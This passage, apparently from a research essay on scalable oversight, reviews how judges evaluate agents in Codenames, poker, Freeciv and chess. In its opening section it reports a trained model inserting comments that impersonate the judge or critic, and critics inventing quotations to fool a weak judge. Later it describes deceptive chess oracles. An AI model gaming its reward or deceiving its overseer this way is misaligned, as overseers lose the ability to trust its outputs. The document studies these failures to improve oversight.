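In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol close to the critiques protocol with much stronger models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge was given only the solution, its approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, much as the true score did in Codenames with the adversarial incentive. When the same model was also trained to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

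Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it also kept accuracy up as training continued. This matters more because a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

The model trained without a critic also learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Codenames cannot reveal this kind of weakness when the clue giver can write only a clue and a list of targets.

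Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Codenames is a harsher test than an instruction in a prompt because the incentive to mislead is part of the reward, so training reinforces it.

Critics can also mislead. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the other side had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

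Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when critics help. They compared judges with and without a critic on code and logic tasks, using five pairs of models without training them. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by getting it to reject wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

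The Codenames program meets the second condition automatically, because it checks every critique by querying the guesser. A commenter on the original post pointed out a related simplification. A critic can never be too persuasive, because the strongest possible critique names the closest bad word, which also determines the true score. The commenter suggested adding neutral words to the board and limiting how many words the overseer may look up. A critic could then raise false alarms about harmless words, and the true score would show how many good clues the overseer rejected because of those alarms.

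## Outcomes affected by chance

In the simplified Codenames, the same clue on the same board always earned the same score, so a low score could not be due to bad luck. In games with cards or dice, it can be. Suppose a poker agent must pay 50 chips to stay in a hand, the pot already holds 150, and the agent has a 40% chance of winning. It will gain 150 chips 40% of the time and lose 50 chips 60% of the time, for an average gain of 30, so an overseer is right to approve the bet. But each time the agent loses, the hand is recorded as an approved failure.

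### Judging a decision by its result

When chance affects a game's outcome, the outcome can be a misleading measure of the agent's decisions. People often misjudge decisions in the same way. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

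Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, in which 40 students rated decisions from −30 to 30. In one case, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200 instead. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

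In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions. They did not use the original design, in which each student rated both versions of a case and could remember the earlier answer.

A human overseer who knows the result of a game will probably show outcome bias, which is one more reason to hide the result. But hiding it doesn't help if the researcher then counts the overseer's approval as an error whenever the agent loses, because the measure itself then has outcome bias.

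Results still provide some evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reasonably lower a judge's opinion when the decision maker may have known something the judge did not. Repeated results can also reveal unknown odds, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals how many are red. We can therefore learn a good deal about an overseer from the win rate over many hands they approved, but almost nothing from one loss.

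### Correcting the win rate for luck

Suppose all approved play is either sound or unsound. Sound play wins with probability q and unsound play with probability r. If a share x of the approved play is sound, approved play wins at the rate

w = xq + (1 − x)r.

Subtracting r from both sides gives w − r = x(q − r), so

x = (w − r)/(q − r).

With q = 0.60, r = 0.40 and w = 0.55, the sound share is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Although 45% of approved games ended in failure, only 25% of the approvals were mistakes. Even if the overseer approved only sound play, 40% of approved games would end in failure.

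The formula has the same structure as the correction for an unreliable judge, except that the game's result is now the unreliable test. It also magnifies sampling error, because dividing by a small q − r enlarges any error in w. After n approved games, the standard error of x is

√(w(1 − w)/n) / (q − r).

After 100 games the standard error is about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.26 to beyond 1, and the overseer might be faultless or wrong about most of what it approves. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 0.2475/(0.05 × 0.20)² = 2,475 approved games. An overseer who approves 70% of games would have to judge about 3,500 to reach that number.

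The calculation assumes that q and r are known. If sound play really wins 65% of the time, the sound share in the example is 0.60 instead of 0.75, and collecting more approved games will not reveal the mistake. A researcher could measure q and r by having experts or an engine sort a sample of play into sound and unsound, then counting how often each kind wins. But anyone who can do that can already judge decisions directly, so the correction is mainly useful when expert judgment is too expensive to apply to every game.

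The formula also assumes that, for play of a given quality, luck is independent of approval. A poker overseer who sees the agent's cards can easily violate this assumption by approving mostly strong hands. Suppose that with strong hands, sound play wins 70% of the time and unsound play 50%. If only a quarter of the approved play is sound, it wins 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 55% of the time. The formula, still using win rates of 0.60 for sound play and 0.40 for unsound play, gives a sound share of 0.75 instead of the true 0.25. Measuring q and r separately for strong and weak hands would fix this error.

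### How much chance decides in different games

The difference between q and r depends heavily on the game. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, estimated the role of skill from the results of millions of matches. They gave every player an Elo rating, a number that rises after wins and falls after losses, by more when the result is surprising. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected score is

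1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. In a game of pure chance, nobody stays ahead for long and the ratings bunch together. A wide spread means that past results predict future ones.

The first two columns of figures below come from their data. The last column is an illustration that assumes an average opponent, sound play by someone one standard deviation above average, unsound play by someone one standard deviation below, and approved play that is half sound and half unsound.

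| Game | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better than the opponent | Matches before that player has a 75% chance of having won more than half | Approved matches for a standard error of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 83.3% | 1 | about 230 |
| Chess | 72.9% | 3 | about 480 |
| Backgammon | 53.6% | 89 | about 19,000 |
| Two-player poker | 53.3% | 105 | about 23,000 |

A poker match here is a whole tournament, in which two people play until one has all the chips. The result of a single hand depends even more on chance. By this measure, poker resembles chess with three out of four results replaced by a coin flip. The last column somewhat overstates the number for chess, because draws make its results less variable.

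These percentages depend on the players as well as the rules. The Go games came from a public website and the chess games from a large database of standard-length play, so the figure for Go may be higher only because its players differed more in strength. Neither game has dice, and the upsets come from uneven play and from other players' choices. *Ludometrics* (2018) also warns against placing games on a single scale from luck to skill, since poker has a lot of both.

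*ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021), which is about a German card game, criticizes Duersch and colleagues for using only the results and ignoring the cards dealt. A researcher who has a record of the cards can improve on this by taking them into account.

### More games, the same luck, or no result at all

The simplest remedy is to play more games, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. That may be easy when programs play each other, but it is expensive with people. The match that tested the poker program Libratus took four professionals 20 days, and they shared a $200,000 prize pool (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that poker players consider huge. (The big blind is the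 larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Yet after 80,000 hands, the result was on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*). In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can average over replays from a saved position.

Another remedy is to compare agents or moves under the same luck. Two agents can play the same deals from the same seats, or the game program can reuse one random seed for both, the number that determines its sequence of dice rolls or cards. To check a single approval, a researcher could play out the game after the approved move and again after a rejected one, with the same cards to come. If each result has variance σ² and the correlation between the two is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the comparison needs a fifth as many pairs of games as it would with independent luck.

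Using the same luck in two games helps less as the games diverge. If one agent's move leads to an extra dice roll, every later roll may shift by one place, so the games no longer have the same rolls at the same points. Human players also can't replay a deal they remember, so a match between people needs a second pair of players. Shared luck supports only a comparison, which that luck can still bias. If the shared rolls favour aggressive play, the aggressive move will look better both times.

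A researcher can evaluate the decision itself instead of its result. In the opening example, this means labeling the bet by its average gain of 30 chips, regardless of who won the hand. Each decision then needs only one evaluation, but the label is only as accurate as the evaluator, as with the chess engine. The evaluator must also use only what the agent could have known. If the opponent happened to hold an unbeatable hand, a calculation that included the opponent's cards would rate the bet as bad and so reintroduce outcome bias.

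### AIVAT and the poker results

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, subtracts an estimate of luck from the agent's result. Suppose the dealer gives the agent a good or a bad card with equal probability, and a rough formula values them at +10 and −10 chips, so the average value before the deal is 0. If the agent gets the good card and wins 12 chips, AIVAT subtracts the card's estimated value of 10 and records +2. If the agent gets the bad card and loses 7, AIVAT adds 10 and records +3. The correction reduces the difference between the two results from 19 chips to 1.

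In general, for a chance event with observed result o, the correction is

E[u(a)] − u(o),

where u is the formula that estimates value, called the value function, and E[u(a)] is its average over everything that could have happened. This correction averages zero over many hands even if u is badly wrong, so it does not bias the estimate. A poor value function simply removes less of the luck.

AIVAT, by Burch and colleagues, extends MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for chance events such as the deal. Good poker players also randomise, for instance by bluffing with a certain hand 30% of the time. If the researcher knows the agent's probabilities, AIVAT can treat the agent's choices as chance events and correct for them too. An opponent who can't see the agent's cards would have acted the same way whatever they were, so AIVAT can also use one played hand to estimate the result for every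 hand the agent might have held, weighting each by how likely the agent was to play it that way.

The next table shows the effect over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A weak program played a copy of itself, so the true average is zero. The savings are calculated from the standard deviations, since the number of hands needed rises with the square of the standard deviation.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, relative to counting chips |
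| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imagined private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT's saving was almost the same against a much stronger opponent, even though the value function still came from the weak program. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective for DeepStack, a stronger poker program with better value estimates.

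AIVAT requires a value function and the action probabilities of at least one player. An agent's developer has these probabilities, but other people often do not. Kim and Sandholm, for example, had the published hands of the poker program Pluribus but not its strategy, so their version of AIVAT reduced to MIVAT.

Correcting for chance changed the estimate of how well the poker program Pluribus played. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its developers had the probabilities AIVAT requires and used it to estimate a gain of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. An overseer who had approved of Pluribus's play would have looked wrong by the chip count but probably right after the correction.

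The guarantee against bias holds only if the researcher chooses the value function before seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm showed this by fitting value functions to the Pluribus hands after seeing the results. One set of functions made each of the 14 players appear to have won, and another made each appear to have lost, all with very high statistical significance. When they instead chose functions to minimise the variance, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

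The paper also proposes giving less weight to hands whose estimated value is uncertain, though this can introduce some bias. The weighting lowered the estimator's standard error from 99 to 75, which reduced the number of hands needed by 43%. The unweighted estimator did worse than counting chips, which had a standard error of 88, so the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands than chip counting does.

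The corrections for luck average zero over all hands, but not necessarily over the approved ones. If an overseer approves mainly when the agent holds good cards, the corrections for those cards will be mostly negative in the approved hands. The overseer cannot know which cards will be dealt after the verdict, so the corrections for those cards still average zero, and a researcher can safely apply them to approved hands alone.

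### Holding the dice fixed to study the judge

Researchers can hold luck fixed to measure how much a verdict depends on the judge. Epstein (2026) did this in the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, which is about wargames where an adjudicator decides what each player's action achieves. In his exercise, a player states an action's chance of success, and the adjudicator turns it into a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

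Epstein took 378 scripted actions from nine games and had different adjudicators rule on them again, with the same text and die roll. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the difficulty at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the total of 12 succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own numbers, chose a difficulty of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

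If there had been a new roll, nobody could have attributed that change to the adjudicator. Under the rulebook, actions had an average success chance of about 74%. If every action had that chance, rolling again would change about 38% of the results even if the rulings stayed the same.

Epstein did not replay whole games because, once a ruling changes, the players face a different situation and act differently, so later differences no longer come from the adjudicator alone. Each judge also saw its own earlier rulings in the game, so that one input did vary.

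Fixing the dice rolls does not remove the judge's inconsistency. To measure it, Epstein had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 rule on the same actions again. He then compared the inconsistency with the effect of replacing one model with the other.

| Adjudication method | Results changed when Opus 5 ruled again | Results changed when Gemini ruled again | Results changed by swapping the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
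| The judge adjusts the rulebook's numbers | 2.9% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| The judge sets the numbers alone | 15.9% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

Two equally inconsistent but otherwise identical judges would disagree on about 15% of the results, which would account for most of the 17.5% disagreement between the models. The remaining 3 percentage points or so are too small to confirm with nine games. Without the repeated runs, the full 17.5% would look like a large difference between the models.

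A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results but raised the number of successes only from 271 to 279, so it must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancel in the total, much as approved failures and rejected successes cancel in the approval-success gap.

Epstein's adjudicators help determine the result of the exercise, so there is no independent outcome to check their rulings against. Finished games of poker or backgammon do have recorded results. A researcher can show an overseer the same games twice, with the results hidden, and count how many verdicts change. If 15% change when nothing else is different, a shift of that size after the agent's training may come from the overseer's inconsistency rather than the training.

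## Judging positions before the game is over

A strategy game can last for hundreds of turns. An overseer who judges it midway cannot see the result and has to rely on signs of progress, such as the number of cities, the size of the army or the current score. These signs can be misleading, because a player who spends heavily on research may trail for 50 turns and then overtake everyone.

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Civilization V, where eight players compete and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. The game's running score predicted the winner well only in games won by conquest. The researchers also trained statistical models to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. In 146 of 551 games (26.5%), the winner was not the player these estimates rated strongest over the game as a whole.

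### Scoreboard traps

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization, to study how often the current score misleads. Four players compete, usually for 120 turns, and the score counts things such as citizens, technologies and wonders. The outcome is a player's final score.

A pair of positions is called a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. Researchers measured how common these traps are in eight games, taking the current score to be whatever number a player would normally look at.

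| Game | Current score | Share of pairs that are traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |
| Go on a small board | Area held | 39% |
| 2048, a number puzzle | Points | 31% |
| Freeciv, main ruleset | Score | 26% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
| Settlers of Catan | Visible victory points | 14% |
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |

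These rates also depend on who was playing. Most of the players were deliberately weak programs, and the Hearts players chose cards at random.

In Freeciv's main ruleset, the trap rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last, as the current score came closer to being the final one. The rate did not consistently rise with game length. It was 30% for 60-turn games and 54% for 80-turn games, with only ten games each, and 26% for the 40 games of 120 turns in the table.

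The pairs in the table come from different games, so one player may have had a better starting place. Liu and colleagues therefore also paired attempts that an agent in training made from the same start, comparing them at the same turn. At turns 50–69, 22% of these pairs were traps, compared with 4% of pairs from different starts. A good starting place tends to raise both the current score and the final one, which makes the current score look like a better guide to the agent's decisions than it is.

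### Replaying the rest of the game

To find out where a position leads, Liu and colleagues saved it and played the rest of the game several times:

1. Save the complete state of the game at some turn.
2. Continue from it eight times with different random seeds, letting Freeciv's built-in bots play every side to the end.
3. Average the player's eight final scores to get the position's replay value.
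4. Pair the position with one from another game, at most ten turns earlier or later.
5. Keep the pair only if the replay values differ by more than twice their pooled standard error.
6. Label the pair a trap if the position with the higher current score has the lower replay value.

Suppose position A has a current score of 30 and position B has 24. Replays from A average 52 points with a standard error of 3, and replays from B average 66 with a standard error of 4. The standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5. B's average is 14 points higher than A's, which is more than twice that error, so the pair counts as a trap. If B had averaged 60, the difference would be only 8, and the researchers would have dropped the pair.

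The fifth step removes pairs whose order may be due to luck, but it also removes close calls, so the trap rates do not cover choices between two similar positions.

For positions from the agent's own games, the researchers used the final score of the game actually played. They kept a pair of positions if the final scores differed by at least six points. These labels take less work to produce, but each includes all the luck of a single game.

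### How language models judged the pairs

Liu and colleagues gave six language models written descriptions of two positions and asked which would lead to the better outcome. The descriptions included every player's score and the judged player's gold, technologies, cities and units. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever option comes first. The test had 300 trap pairs and 300 other pairs.

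| Judge | Correct on other pairs | Correct on trap pairs | Correct on trap pairs after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 26% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on replay outcomes | 88% | 77.5% | – |

The warning was a sentence telling the model that the visible score can mislead and that the future outcome decides. It helped a little, but every model still did worse than guessing.

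A wrong choice in a trap pair resembles an approved failure, because the judge prefers a position that looks successful but ends worse. However, scoring 26–34% on trap pairs does not mean that a judge is worse than chance overall. The researchers selected these pairs because the score points the wrong way. A judge that always picks the higher score will get every trap pair wrong and every other pair right. If a share t of all pairs are traps,

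overall accuracy = t × accuracy on traps + (1 − t) × accuracy on other pairs.

The next table applies this formula to three trap rates found in Freeciv, assuming that the judges' accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same.

| Share of traps | Always picking the higher score | GPT-6 Astra | Trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% (end of the game) | 92% | 78% | 87% |
| 26% (whole game) | 74% | 69% | 85% |
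| 55% (start of the game) | 45% | 56% | 82% |

If 26% of pairs were traps, GPT-6 Astra would be right more than two-thirds of the time, but going by the score alone would be slightly more accurate. The last row probably overstates how good the trained judge is, because it turned out to be weak early in the game. In a direct measurement of overall accuracy on 3,592 training pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the replay outcome 68% of the time, and 49% of the time on the traps among them.

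GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have made the opposite mistake in Othello, relying too little on the disc count. It chose correctly in 81% of trap pairs but only 49% of the others. Its accuracy on traps alone would overstate how well it judges Othello positions.

### Training a judge on replay outcomes

The trained judge, CivTelescope, is a fine-tuned version of the small Qwen model that got 26% of the trap pairs right. It was trained on 10,800 pairs labelled with outcomes. On traps, it was right 2.3 to 3.0 times as often as the untrained models. The paper describes this as 1.3 to 2.0 times more accurate, counting only the increase.

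To check that the labels made the difference, the researchers trained two more judges, both on the same 3,592 pairs. The judge trained on replay outcomes got 61% of the trap pairs right, while the one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's choices got 39%. The second judge was not much better than Sol itself and had picked up most of Sol's errors.

The full judge learned more than how to reverse the score. It was also the most accurate judge on ordinary pairs, and it still got 69% of the traps right when the researchers hid all the score numbers, compared with 11% when it saw only those numbers.

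The trained model's advantage was smaller under Freeciv's older ruleset, which it had not seen in training. There it got 59% of the trap pairs right and GPT-6 Astra got 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. On ordinary pairs, the trained model got 74% right, compared with 82% for the untrained Qwen model.

### Using the judge's verdicts as the reward

Liu and colleagues then used the judge to train an agent, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Training began with positions that had 20 turns left, then moved to 40, 80 and finally all 120 turns. They compared the judge's reward with two alternatives, the final score alone and the current score throughout the game.

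The judge only compares positions, so the researchers had to convert its choices into points. They had it compare the agent's position with four reference positions whose final scores they knew, then averaged its probabilities that the agent's position was better. If the reference scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the average probability is 0.5, the estimate is 25, the middle of the reference scores.

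Let Φ(s) be this estimate for position s, and R the final score. The training signal for decision t is

A_t = Σ λ^(k−t) × [Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] + λ^(T−t) × [R − Φ(s_T)],

where the sum runs from k = t to T − 1 and s_T is the last position judged. The first part rewards later rises in the estimate, with less weight on more distant ones. The second part corrects the last estimate using the recorded result. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates would cancel and leave R − Φ(s_t). The researchers used λ = 0.9, so for a decision 40 steps before the end, the correction has a weight of only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The judge's approval therefore supplies almost all of the signal for early decisions.

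The next table shows how many points the agent's average final score rose in each phase. Each number is the average of three training runs, tested on 45 positions from games not used in training.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | Full game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
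| Current score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 |

With 80 turns left, the judge's reward produced a 77% larger gain than the final score did, and the gain was larger in all three runs. Traps were still common at this stage, and the judge could already tell good positions from bad ones. With 20 or 40 turns left, the judge's reward was no better than the simpler rewards.

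In the full game, the judge was weak in the opening. At turns 10–29, its estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with the final score, compared with 0.35 for the current score. Two hybrid rewards therefore start with one of the simpler signals and gradually switch to the judge, whose weight is 12% at turn 25, 50% at turn 35 and 88% at turn 45. Both hybrids beat the judge alone in every run, but their lead over the current score is small compared with the variation between runs. Using the judge first and the final score later gained only 1.76 points.

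These gains do not rank the finished agents. Most agents began each phase where their own previous phase had ended, so an agent that had learned less earlier could have more left to gain. After the last phase, the average final scores in the full game were nearly equal:

| Reward | Average final score |
| --- | --- |
| Final score, then judge | 23.35 |
| Current score | 23.29 |
| Final score only | 23.21 |
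| Current score, then judge | 22.37 |
| Judge | 21.30 |

The untrained model averaged 7.38, so the agent improved a great deal with every reward. But the study does not show that a judge trained on replays produces a better player in the end.

At every stage of the game, the current score predicted how positions would rank by final score better than the judge did, but with 80 turns left it was the least useful reward. This may be because the rankings compare positions from different starts. A position with a good start tends to stay ahead, so the current score helps predict the result, but it does not show which of an agent's decisions was better.

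In another test, the researchers replaced the recorded final score with the judge's estimate of the final position and gave the agent no other reward. With 40 turns left, the agent's score did not improve during training. It improved when the judge rated every decision and the recorded result corrected the last estimate, and it improved faster with the recorded result alone. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent with the replaced score started from the untrained model. Still, the test does not support using the judge's approval in place of a result that the game already records.

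### Who plays the rest of the game

A replay value depends on the continuation policy, which is whoever plays on from the saved position. In the Freeciv replays this was usually a built-in bot, and a position that is good for a bot may be bad for the agent. In an invented example, position A has few cities and a large army, while position B has many cities and a small army. B is good for the bots because they can defend its cities, but bad for the agent because it loses them.

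| Position | Average final score if bots continue | Average final score if the agent continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 22 |

An overseer who knows the agent well would correctly say that A is better for it, but the bots' label would count this judgment as an error.

The same problem affects methods for labelling steps in mathematical reasoning. To judge a step, researchers let a language model complete the solution from that point several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this estimates the completing model's chance of success, not whether the step was correct. A weak model may fail after a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a model, by reflecting on its work, makes an earlier step look better than it was. A strong game player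 could similarly rescue a bad position and hide the agent's mistake.

In *Athena* (2025), labels for the steps in solutions to 50 questions were 78.2% accurate when a weak model completed the solutions and 83.4% accurate when a strong one did. Labels on which the two models agreed were 94.1% accurate. A Freeciv study could similarly keep only the pairs on which two continuation policies agree, but this would discard the positions whose value depends on the player.

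Letting the agent play on from a position would show what that position is worth to the agent, but it can be slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter language model took 3–6 seconds per move. At that speed, eight replays of 80 moves each, run one after another, would take about half an hour to an hour for a single position. *ProAct* therefore used random moves, which could finish more than 1,000 games of 2048 in under 3 seconds. The resulting values are precise, but they measure what a position is worth to a player who moves at random.

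The agent's own continuations may also reveal little about its decisions. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), an agent had to repair faults in an emulated computer network. When the researchers restarted it from 102 saved states, it never succeeded from 85 of them and always succeeded from 16. The estimated chance of success was therefore the same before and after most actions. If an agent fails whatever it does, a sensible action and a harmful one both get a value of zero.

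A stronger continuation policy does not always give better values. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, Silver and Tesauro (2009) used replays to estimate a position's value under perfect play, and showed that whether the two players' errors cancel out can matter more than how small they are. In one of their simulations, the players lost an average of 0.1 and 0.2 points per move, a difference that would bias the estimate by 5 points after 50 moves each. Two weaker players who each lost 0.5 points per move would leave the estimate unbiased, because their errors would cancel on average.

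The same effect appeared in Go on a 5 × 5 board. Further training raised one program's Elo rating from 816 to 947 when it played directly. But when a second program used it to play out games and chose moves from the results, the second program's rating fell from 1234 to 1159. A program trained for balance was rated only 719 on its own, but the second program was rated 1367 when it used that one for the playouts.

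In the Freeciv study, some of the training labels and most of the reference positions came from the agent's own games, and the researchers updated the reference positions as the agent improved. This should reduce the mismatch between the bots and the agent. But the judge's test pairs also came from the bots' and the agent's games, so its 77.5% accuracy does not measure how well it would judge positions for a different player.

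Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that such judgments can transfer between kinds of player. They separated language-model players from other players in Civilization V, then trained predictors of the winner on one group and tested them on the other. With this separation, their main predictor's chance of ranking a randomly chosen eventual winner above a randomly chosen loser fell only from 86.5% to 84.4%. However, the two groups shared much of their play, because the language models set only the overall strategy and the game's built-in program handled everyone's tactics.

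A Freeciv researcher could test the labels more directly by replaying a sample of the pairs with the agent in place of the bots and counting how many labels reverse. The overseer also needs to know who will continue the game, because which position is better can depend on who plays it.

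## Outcomes that depend on opponents, partners and advisers

A result depends on the other players, just as it depends on whoever plays on from a saved position. A chess agent can blunder and still beat a weak opponent, and a careless card player can score well because an excellent partner makes up for the mistakes. A player can also ignore an adviser's terrible recommendation and go on to win. In each case, an overseer who approved the bad work appears to have judged it correctly. Other players can also spoil good work, which makes a correct approval look like an error.

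In Codenames, a clue's label can depend heavily on who is guessing. Suppose Ana and Ben each guess from the same board, on which "bank" and "storm" belong to the other side. Given the clue "shore", Ana finds "sand" but then picks "bank", because she thinks of a river bank. Ben thinks of a bank only as a place that keeps money, so he finds all three intended words. Given the clue "sail", Ana finds "boat" and "wave", but Ben picks "storm" after "boat".

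| Clue | Words Ana finds | Words Ben finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "shore", for three words | 1 (failure) | 3 (success) |
| "sail", for two words | 2 (success) | 1 (failure) |

An overseer who approves "shore" and rejects "sail" is right about both clues if Ben is guessing and wrong about both if Ana is. The simplified Codenames experiment avoided this problem by having the same program guess throughout.

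Averaging over many guessers helps only if we know the mix of guessers. If *a* is the share who think like Ana and the rest think like Ben, guessers find an average of 3 − 2*a* words from "shore" and 1 + *a* from "sail". "Sail" is therefore the better clue only if more than two-thirds of guessers think like Ana.

### Friendly and deceptive chess oracles

When a player has an adviser, the result also depends on whether the player follows the advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from an oracle that plays far better than the player or the opponent. The paper uses "oracle" to mean an AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. The player would randomly get either a friendly oracle, which tries to help the player win, or a deceptive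 one, which tries to make the player lose.

The player would know the probability of each oracle but not which one was giving the advice. Deceptive oracles would be common enough that ignoring all advice would work better than following all of it. To benefit, the player would have to tell good advice from bad. The player therefore oversees the oracle's work, and following a recommendation amounts to approving it.

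The paper describes a design and reports no games. In the initial version, all the players would be AI programs that learn by playing. The design includes two useful controls. The first is to make the player and the opponent equally strong, so that any advantage from the advice is easier to see. The second is to test the player without an oracle, because training with oracles could change how well it plays alone, and to adjust its computing power until it matches the opponent.

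The other control is to have the player choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle recommends. If the original move would lose 80 centipawns and the recommended one 20, switching saves 60. If the player keeps the original move, the oracle deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

A player in a nearly hopeless position has little to lose and may follow an oracle that is probably deceptive, so following advice doesn't always show trust. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest recording the player's estimated chance of winning alongside each decision. They also suggest a version of go in which the player tries to maximise the final score, because bad advice could then almost always make the result worse.

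They want to learn how high the probability of a friendly oracle must be before the player stops ignoring its advice. A threshold of 40% would worry them more than one of 20%.

Both oracles have to consider how their advice looks to the player. A deceptive oracle that recommends obvious blunders will lose the player's trust, but if it recommends too many good moves, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help. A friendly oracle may know a winning move that looks absurd to a person. The player may reject that move, but recommending a weaker move that is easier to understand gives up some of the oracle's advantage.

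### The Deception Chess games

Two years later, people tried a similar arrangement with human advisers. According to LessWrong's *Chess* page, a user called Zane proposed it on 25 October 2023. Nine days later, Zane published an account of the first game, *Deception Chess* (2023). In each game, a player faced a chess program and discussed moves online with three stronger players. One of these advisers wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

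| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Rated very roughly 1500–1600 | Rated about 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, officially 1600 but probably 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% confident that a dishonest adviser was the honest one | Sure that one liar was lying, and 90% confident about the other after learning that there were two |

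The ratings of Alex and his advisers are approximate US Chess Federation equivalents, and Zane estimated Komodo 12's strength on the same scale. With ratings of 850 for Alex and 1250 for Komodo, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of 9% without help. An adviser rated 1550 would have an expected score of 85% against Komodo. The win is therefore some evidence that the advice helped Alex, but it doesn't show that he knew whom to trust.

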